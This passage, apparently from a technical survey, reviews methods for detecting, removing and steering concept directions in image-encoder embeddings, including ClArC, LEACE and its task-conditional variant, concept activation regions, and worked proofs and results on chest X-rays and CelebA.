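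Many cues can't be painted into a picture so easily. For these, the researchers added concept vectors inside VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, and retrained only the later layers. To test the result, they added the same vector to every validation image. The retrained networks performed far better on this test than networks retrained without the vector, and were equally accurate on unaltered images. However, the test shows only that a network ignores the vector, and the vector may not match the cue. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision suggested that the method had worked for mannequin heads but not for a coloured pattern on ocarinas, a type of flute.

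The same test is even less informative for the projective form, because projecting out v gives the same result for h and h + αv. In one case, adding a "mannequin head" vector lowered the average normalised score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and projection brought it back to 0.87. Projection would undo the addition of any vector, whatever it represented. Projection also changed the average scores of unaltered images by no more than 0.03, which is more informative. On digits with real colour, projecting out the learned vectors improved accuracy while projecting out random vectors lowered it, so the benefit depended on the direction.

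Sometimes the concept can't be separated from the class using the available images. In ImageNet's class "stole", a kind of shawl, the pictures with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole. Attempting to remove "rounded corners" at a late layer mainly reduced the influence of the stole itself.

### Comparison with other repair methods

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repair methods under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the rarest combinations of class and cue had only eight training images and two validation images. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on each dataset and then tried to repair it with each of these methods:

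- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a subset in which every combination of class and cue is equally common.
- Group DRO continues to train the whole network, with more weight on the combinations that it handles worst.
- Projective ClArC removes the cue's direction at a chosen layer. Here the researchers also retrained the later layers.
- Right Reason ClArC retrains the network with the penalty described above.
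- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each picture with an image generator until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher identifies the altered pictures whose true class is still the same, and these join the training set with their original labels.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged across the four combinations of class and cue. In the first four rows, the cue matches the class in 98% of the training images.

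| Task (cue) | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour in tissue (hospital's colour tint) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
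| Maturity of an ovarian follicle (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| *Average of all nine datasets* | *64.7* | *68.8* | *71.3* | *75.2* | *78.9* | *84.1* |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but it was also the most resource-intensive method. Its teacher would normally be a human expert, but here it was a classifier trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods did not have. Projective ClArC improved the result on every dataset, and its retraining usually took only a minute or two.

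DFR is the closest alternative to a concept vector for a frozen encoder, since it retrains only the head and needs the same labels for the cue. Its average is low partly because the datasets were small. It usually had only 32 training images, and in most cases the network already classified them all correctly. On the follicles, where it had 372, it gained 10 points and came second. With a few hundred labelled images, retraining the head on balanced data is therefore a baseline worth testing before any edit to a frozen encoder's features.

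Another result raises doubts about editing the final embedding. When the task was to recognise blond hair, projecting out sex worked poorly in the last two or three layers tested. However, the networks had learned all their features from the biased images, so the result may not apply to a pretrained encoder.

The small validation sets also made it hard to choose good settings. On the follicles, the researchers selected an SVM vector for projective ClArC, which reached 76.6% on the test set. The pattern-based vector with the same settings would have reached 81.1%. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

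### Why equalising the averages can reverse the cue

Delzer and Bender advise computing the vector from images of a single class, which holds the task label constant. This matters in He and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, and of those without one, 11% do. The difference, β = 0.77, measures how strongly the tube and the diagnosis are associated.

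Suppose that a tube always moves the embedding by a, and a collapsed lung always moves it by g. The difference in means between images with and without a tube is then

δ = a + βg,

so it contains 77% of the effect of a collapsed lung, much as the CelebA vectors contained part of the difference between men and women.

An affine edit h′ = Ph + b achieves linear guardedness only if Pδ = 0, which means that

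Pa = −βPg.

After the edit, a tube therefore has 77% of the effect of a collapsed lung, in the opposite direction. This is true of every such edit, including LEACE and projection along the difference in means. If the edited effect of a collapsed lung is one unit along some direction, the four groups lie at these positions:

| | With tube | Without tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.23 | 1 |
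| No collapsed lung | −0.77 | 0 |
| *Average, weighted by frequency* | *0.11* | *0.11* |

The averages are equal, as intended, but a treated collapsed lung is now hard to distinguish from an ordinary X-ray. A person who knows the diagnosis can still tell whether there is a tube, because the tube shifts the position by −0.77 in both rows.

### The proof

He and colleagues proved that this conflict does not depend on the linear assumption or on a particular edit. Let π₁ be the share of images with the concept that are in the positive task class, and π₀ the same share for images without the concept. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average edited embeddings of the positive and negative task classes.

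Suppose the edit hides the concept from linear probes within each task class. Images with and without the concept then have the same average embedding within each class, so the average of all images with the concept is

(1 − π₁)m₀ + π₁m₁ = m₀ + π₁(m₁ − m₀).

For images without the concept, it is m₀ + π₀(m₁ − m₀). To hide the concept from linear probes across all images as well, these two averages must be equal, which means that

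(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀) = 0.

If the task and the concept are associated, π₁ and π₀ differ, so m₁ must equal m₀. A linear head then can't predict the task better than a constant guess. An edit that keeps a linear signal for the task must therefore leave the concept linearly readable, either across all images or within at least one task class.

A version of the proof also covers nonlinear classifiers. If the edited embedding is statistically independent of a concept associated with the task, both overall and within each task class, it contains no information about the task, however good the nonlinear erasure method is.

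When the task and the concept are not associated, both conditions can hold, but LEACE does not guarantee the second. Suppose a concept raises one entry of the embedding in one task class and lowers it by the same amount in the other. If the classes are equally common and equally likely to show the concept, the two effects cancel in the overall averages. LEACE then leaves the embeddings unchanged, even though the concept is easy to predict from the embedding within each class.

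### What the task label already reveals

Anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can guess, without seeing the embedding, that the patient may have a tube. This kind of guess is called imputation, and He and colleagues distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the information the embedding adds about the concept once the task label is known.

To see how far the label alone can go, give every image a score of 1 if it shows a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Then compare a random image with a tube to a random image without one. The image with the tube has the higher score with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and the lower score with probability (1 − π₁)π₀. Otherwise they tie, which counts as half. The AUC for detecting tubes is therefore

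1/2 + [π₁(1 − π₀) − (1 − π₁)π₀]/2 = 1/2 + β/2.

The highest AUC an attacker can get from the label alone is 1/2 + |β|/2, since the scores can be reversed if β is negative. For the chest tubes, it is 0.886. An attack on the embeddings with a higher AUC proves that they leak something beyond the diagnosis, but a lower AUC doesn't prove that they leak nothing more. An attacker may rank patients with different diagnoses badly and still recognise the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

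A linear probe that performs at chance can mislead for the same reason. In the table of positions above, the average position is the same with and without tubes, so a linear probe for tubes can do no better than a constant guess under the usual losses. If the diagnosis is added as an input, the probe can separate the images perfectly. A better test computes the AUC only from pairs of images with the same task label.

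### Removing the concept within each task class

Since no edit can satisfy both conditions, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which hides the concept within each task class and accepts that the class itself reveals something about it. Let δ₁ be the difference in means between images with and without the concept in the positive task class, and δ₀ the same difference in the negative class. Put the two side by side as the columns of a matrix C. If they point in different directions, the edit is

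h′ = h − C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

With a single column δ, this is ordinary LEACE. The edit requires task and concept labels only during fitting. It changes the embeddings less than any other affine edit that makes the average embeddings with and without the concept equal within each class. It can still harm task performance if the concept's effect within the classes overlaps with the direction that separates the classes.

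The researchers tested the edits using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung was visible in 3,196 of them, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. The researchers fitted the edits on one group of patients, trained two attackers (logistic regression and a small neural network) on another, and tested on a third. The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Each AUC comes from whichever attacker did better in validation.

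| | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Treated collapse (with tube) against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated collapse (no tube) against images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
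| Tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear head's AUC by 0.176, and task-conditional LEACE lowered it by 0.042. As the calculation above suggests, LEACE did the most harm to the detection of treated cases. It offered no better protection, because the attackers recognised tubes among patients with the same diagnosis about equally well after either edit. The attackers' AUC for all patients was lower after LEACE, but only because the diagnosis is harder to recover from its embeddings.

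A useful classifier should find collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet, but both edits made the linear head worse at this (third row). Task-conditional LEACE reduced the advantage of treated cases over untreated ones from 0.063 to 0.033, so the head relied less on the tube but did not become better at recognising the disease.

Task-conditional LEACE was also imprecise where data were scarce. Only about 100 of the images used to fit the edit showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and among images without a collapsed lung, a linear attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.65. This AUC fell to 0.50 when the researchers fitted the edit on the same embeddings they released. Under the same conditions, the attacker still reached 0.56 after LEACE, in line with the proof that LEACE must leave some linear leakage.

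The two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results. Task-conditional LEACE reduced the linear head's loss from about 0.17 to about 0.04, but a small neural network could still recognise tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

The chest tubes are a single case with a very strong association. To cover weaker associations, He and colleagues used the same 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four encoders as in their test of nonlinear probes. |β| ranged from almost 0 to 0.68, the value for smiling and high cheekbones.

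LEACE removed very little of the conditional leakage. Among faces with the same task label, attackers still had an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder, and kept 91% to 97% of the advantage over guessing that they had on unedited embeddings. As in the test across all faces, most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, a linear attacker given the task label reached an AUC of only 0.58, or 0.62 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

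Removing the concept also harmed the task more when the two were more strongly associated. Most of the harm came from comparisons between faces that differed in both the task and the concept, as the treated collapsed lungs differed from the images with neither. On these comparisons, LEACE lowered a linear head's AUC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and by 0.031 to 0.039 for the most strongly associated third of pairs. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss for those pairs, but its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It was very slightly worse than LEACE for the most weakly associated third, so there is little reason to prefer it when |β| is close to zero.

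The cost can be estimated before editing. Suppose a head's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, and that it separates the task classes with an AUC of A both among images with the concept and among those without it. If β is positive, linear guardedness lowers the AUC for positive images with the concept against negative images without it to

Φ((1 − β)Φ⁻¹(A)).

With A = 0.886 and β = 0.77, this gives 0.61, close to the 0.614 measured for treated collapsed lungs. The researchers' fuller version allows the two values of A to differ. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons between groups, somewhat more than the actual loss of 0.128. On CelebA, it explained at least 92% of the variation between pairs in this loss.

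### Preserving the task's covariance

SPLINCE, an eraser by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, makes the mean embedding the same for images with and without the concept, while keeping the covariance between the embedding and the task label unchanged. This is impossible if the difference in mean embedding between the task classes points in the same direction as the difference between images with and without the concept. SPLINCE also changes the embeddings at least as much as LEACE does.

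SPLINCE may help when the head is not retrained. But a linear head that is fully retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after either edit, because both methods delete the same direction, δ, and keep all other linear information. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009. The proof also applies to SPLINCE, which must leave the concept linearly readable within at least one task class because it keeps the linear signal for an associated task.

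Another method, proposed for medical embeddings, subtracts δ from every image labelled as having the concept. This is the label-based version of LEACE, apart from a constant shift. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a small neural network's AUC for detecting tubes from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. The formula δ = a + βg suggests that subtracting δ cancels the tube's own effect but also shifts every image with a tube by −βg. This uniform shift may be easier to recognise than the tube was.

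### Separating the concept vectors

Another approach adjusts the vectors before editing. Erogullari and colleagues found that their CelebA vectors for "beard" and "necktie" nearly coincided. They adjusted the trained vectors with a penalty on the cosines between them, which pushes the vectors towards right angles. If the necktie vector is at a right angle to the beard vector, projecting out the necktie vector leaves the beard's projection score unchanged.

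This adjustment requires labels for the correlated concepts too, and it assumes that their true directions are at right angles. Suppose the true directions for neckties and beards instead have a cosine of 0.6. The necktie direction is then 0.6 times the beard direction plus 0.8 times a direction at right angles to it. If the adjusted necktie vector is that second direction, removing it leaves the beard component in place, so a necktie still shifts a face's embedding slightly toward "beard". The adjustment therefore corrects the vector if the correlation exists only in the dataset, but leaves part of the concept behind if the encoder itself represents the two concepts in similar ways.

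### Correcting only the images with the cue

Projective ClArC edits every image, including those without the cue. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva et al., 2024) applies the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the image appears to contain the cue. This leaves the other images unedited, much as the threshold rule does for scaled addition. The condition can also depend on the class, which helps when a cue is misleading for one class but legitimate evidence for another.

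As with that rule, the result depends on the detector. The condition also doesn't improve the vector, so images with the cue can still lose task information. In the chest X-rays, a perfect detector would leave 93% of images unedited, but the edited images would include 39% of the collapsed lungs.

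## When one direction is not enough

The linear assumption is that one direction can be used to detect a concept, scale its strength and add it to other concepts. The evidence is good for detection and weaker for the other two uses.

### Detecting a concept

If the boundary between images with and without a concept were curved, a nonlinear probe should detect the concept better than a linear one. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this with two nonlinear probes: a radial-kernel support vector machine, which classifies an embedding by its distances to training examples, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify rows of tables. With DINOv2, both had an average AUC of 0.88 on CelebA and 0.91 on ISIC, the same as a linear support vector machine and logistic regression. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the linear and nonlinear probes. A curved boundary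 can take more than 500 images per set to learn, so a larger sample might still reveal a difference.

A direction can detect a concept well but fail to remove or add it cleanly. Suppose an encoder maps images without the concept to (0, 0), and images with it equally often to (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first entry detects the concept perfectly, so no nonlinear probe can do better. But projecting out the difference in means, (2, 0), moves the concept images to (0, 1) and (0, −1), where a nonlinear probe can still detect them from the square of the second entry. Adding the concept fails too, because adding (2, 0) to an image without it gives (2, 0), where no real image lies.

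Real embeddings seem to have similar structure, since small neural networks could still detect CelebA attributes after LEACE.

### Concepts in several clusters

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can separate its classes linearly without linearly separating a concept that several classes share. Their example has two striped animals, tigers and zebras, and two plain ones, lions and cows. Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head can tell all four apart, but the striped and plain animals both average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. Every linear score also has an AUC of 0.5. No fixed vector can add stripes to both plain animals, because turning a lion into a tiger takes (0, 2) and turning a cow into a zebra takes (0, −2).

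Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region. They define the concept density at a point h as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, positive) − average of κ(h, negative),

where the kernel κ is large when two embeddings are close. With κ = exp(−distance²/2), the density is 0.37 at the tigers and zebras, −0.37 at the lions and cows, and 0 in the middle. The concept activation region is roughly where the density is positive. To find its boundary in practice, the researchers train a support vector machine with a radial kernel.

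The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than a linear one on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, especially in the deeper layers. The tests used 200 positives and 200 negatives per concept. This result differs from the benchmark result for frozen encoders, possibly because these networks learned only to separate particular classes, while DINOv2 learned from a much broader range of images.

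The method also replaces the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. For birds, this share correlated at 0.86 with the true share of images showing the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison favours the new score because TCAV measures how a class score responds to a concept, not how many images show it. For example, a network can detect stripes in every zebra image without using them to classify the image.

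A region is also harder to use for editing than a vector. It shows whether an embedding is on the concept's side of the boundary, but the edit direction has to be computed separately for each image.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts vary in kind as well as in strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues (2025) that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. A linear probe can still identify each day, because each point on a circle lies furthest out in its own direction. But moving forward a day is a rotation rather than a fixed shift. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday is at 154 degrees to the step from Thursday to Friday, which is almost the opposite direction.

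*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) looked for such structure in image models. It changed the sparse autoencoder so that each feature is a block of several directions, which is active or inactive as a whole. The size of a block's activation shows how strongly the concept is present, and the activation's position within the block shows which variety of the concept is present.

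They trained these autoencoders on patch vectors from the final layer of DINOv3 and used the stable rank to measure how many dimensions each block used. The stable rank is the total squared activation divided by the part along the strongest direction. If three directions contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the total, the stable rank is 6/3 = 2. The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when a block could use 16 dimensions. Blocks of two to four dimensions also gave the most compact description of the patch vectors.

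A clear example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with separate neurons for curves at different angles. A single block covered all the angles. The researchers described its activation at angle θ as a sum of waves:

m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ).

The waves with ω = 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Turning a curve by 180 degrees reverses the first wave but leaves the second unchanged. Adding a vector along the first wave would therefore insert a curve at one angle and suppress the same curve turned upside down.

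Removing such a concept takes several directions. If the columns of V are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the edit is

h′ = h − VVᵀh.

Two directions are enough to remove the whole ring of days. Each extra direction can also remove other information, so that loss needs to be measured again. The number of directions has to be determined from the final embedding, because an encoder can lose structure when it combines the patches. If it averaged them, for example, patches on opposite sides of a ring would cancel out.

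### Concepts as regions around typical points

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, suggest that concepts in DINOv2 are bounded regions around typical points, called archetypes. In their hypothesis, a patch vector is a sum of several mixtures, perhaps one for the kind of animal and another for its position. Each mixture is a weighted average of archetypes:

m = Σ zⱼaⱼ, with zⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ zⱼ = 1.

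The idea comes partly from how transformers work. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the network applies a linear step to each head's output and adds the results. The researchers proved that this produces sums of the proposed form, although a transformer layer also contains a nonlinear network after attention.

Suppose the mixture for the background has the archetypes snow at (2, 0), water at (0, 2) and grass at (0, 0). If water and grass are equally common among the negatives, the difference in means for snow is (2, −1). Adding it moves a grass image to (2, −1) and a water image to (2, 1). The edit is right on average, but it misses the snow archetype by 1 in both cases. Moving each mixture towards the archetype a avoids the error:

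m′ = (1 − t)m + ta.

At t = 1, both images reach (2, 0), and a larger t would take them out of the region. This could explain why steering often stops helping, or starts to do harm, when α is too large.

The evidence for this geometry comes from patch vectors in DINOv2's last layer. Straight lines between two patch vectors quickly moved away from real data, while paths through neighbouring patch vectors stayed close to it, partly because those paths pass through real data points by design. In another test, ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patch vectors with less error than a sparse autoencoder did. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because other geometries could produce the same patterns.

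The edit is also hard to carry out in practice because it requires the background mixture m, and the encoder outputs only the sum of all the mixtures. The paper proves that this sum can generally be split in more than one way, and suggests using earlier layers and attention weights to find the right split. Someone who has stored only the final embeddings can't do this.

### Layers, related concepts and position

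*Explaining Explainability* examines three weaknesses of concept vectors, mostly in convolutional networks. They affect a single final embedding to different degrees.

Vectors from different layers generally don't have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between two layers. For v₁ in the earlier layer and v₂ in the later one to be equivalent, every activation a must satisfy

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

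The paper proves that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step of v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. In ResNet-50, even a v₂ optimised to match an earlier layer's "striped" vector did not fully match it. TCAV scores can therefore disagree between layers. Scores from a late layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores from earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes.

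This problem disappears when all the work is done on one final embedding, but a vector from an inner layer can't simply be reused there. CLIP's last step is an exception because it is linear. It multiplies the inner vector by a matrix W, so adding a concept vector v before this step has exactly the same effect as adding Wv after it.

Entanglement with related concepts is still just as much of a problem. The researchers trained networks on versions of their synthetic dataset, Elements, that differed in how closely "red" and "triangle" were linked. When the two always occurred together, their vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. In a milder version, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles could be red. The network correctly recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red, but "red" still got a high TCAV score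 for that class.

The vectors for different colours had negative cosines with each other, so adding "red" also suppresses green and blue. This helps when changing an object's colour, but is unwanted when a green object should stay in the picture. A difference in means gives negative cosines even if the encoder represents the colours at right angles. For k equally common colours with equally strong effects, the cosine between any two of the vectors is −1/(k − 1), or −0.5 for three colours.

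A concept's position affects its vector most in convolutional layers, which keep a separate set of numbers for each part of the image. In a preliminary test with a ViT-B/16, TCAV scores depended much less on position, even though the researchers had trained the network on classes defined by position.

The DINOv2 study by Fel and colleagues also suggests that the last layers keep less detail about position. A linear probe could recover a patch's exact position in the image up to layer 8, but its accuracy dropped sharply after that. This test used patch vectors, so it doesn't show how much the final embedding depends on where an object is. Comparing vectors from images with the concept on the left and on the right would measure this directly.

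### Tampering with the concept images

All these vectors also depend on trustworthy images. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtle changes to the concept images can make TCAV rate an important concept as irrelevant, or an irrelevant one as important. An editing vector computed from altered images could also be wrong.

Wenkmann and Garreau describe a method by Soni and colleagues (2020) that adds small perturbations to the concept samples during training to make the vector more stable. The method was not a response to the attack, which came later. Keeping the original images and checking where they came from is a sensible precaution with any method.

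### One vector for four tasks

Recent experiments on language models challenge the claims that scaling a vector changes only the strength of its concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's scale. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

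The scores of a linear head on a final embedding can't behave like this, because each score changes in proportion to α. For two vectors and a class with weights u,

u·(v₁ + v₂) = u·v₁ + u·v₂,

so the effect of the sum is the sum of the effects.

The winning class can still change in surprising ways. If three classes have scores of 3, 2 + α and −1 + 2α, the first wins when α is below 1, the second when α is between 1 and 3, and the third when α is above 3. Adding two vectors can also make a third class win. If v₁ adds 3 to class A and 2 to class C, while v₂ adds 3 to class B and 2 to class C, their sum adds 3 to A, 3 to B and 4 to C, so C wins if all three classes started with equal scores. But the change in each score is predictable, and a class that loses its lead as α grows never regains it.

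A single hidden layer is enough to break this pattern. Suppose that α is the input to three ReLU units, which the head combines as

ReLU(α) − 2·ReLU(α − 1) + ReLU(α − 2).

The result rises from 0 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at α = 2 and stays there. One vector can therefore raise a class score at one strength and leave it unchanged at a greater one. The effect of adding two vectors together can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose v₁ and v₂ each add 1 to the input of a unit that computes ReLU(input − 1). If the input starts at 0, neither vector alone changes the output, but together they raise it to 1. An edit inside a transformer passes through many such units, so effects like those Hewitt found have many more ways to arise.

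Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments show that such vectors exist, not that a difference in means typically behaves this way. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to regard averages of activations as more natural than optimised vectors. Hewitt argues that anyone who disagrees should define "natural" precisely enough to rule out the counterexamples. For image embeddings, counterfactual pairs provide at least a partial definition, because we can compare a vector with the change that the concept causes.

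### Using the assumption as a working tool

The strongest argument for keeping the linear assumption is practical. Linear probes matched nonlinear probes at detecting concepts in the benchmark, and a single vector needs few images, is easy to inspect and has a predictable effect on a linear head. The alternatives need more data or information the final embedding doesn't provide, and much of the evidence for them comes from patches or older networks. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that steering by addition works well.

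Hewitt argues against relying on the assumption because it encourages people to trust an edit without testing it. Editing with a vector that detects a concept perfectly can still leave much of the concept in the embeddings, or move them to places where no real image lies. The risk is greater with a nonlinear head, because an edit that works at one strength may have a different effect at another.

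Counterfactual pairs can show how much a single direction misses. For each pair, compute the change d = h₁ − h₀, then find the share of the total squared change that lies along v:

share = Σ (v·d)² / Σ ‖d‖².

In the example at the start of this section, the changes are (2, 1) and (2, −1). With v = (1, 0), the share is 8/10, so v leaves out 20% of the squared change. If adding a second direction raises the share substantially on pairs not used to find that direction, an edit with two directions is worth testing. If many directions each add a little, the change probably depends on the image, and a fixed set of directions will not remove it cleanly.
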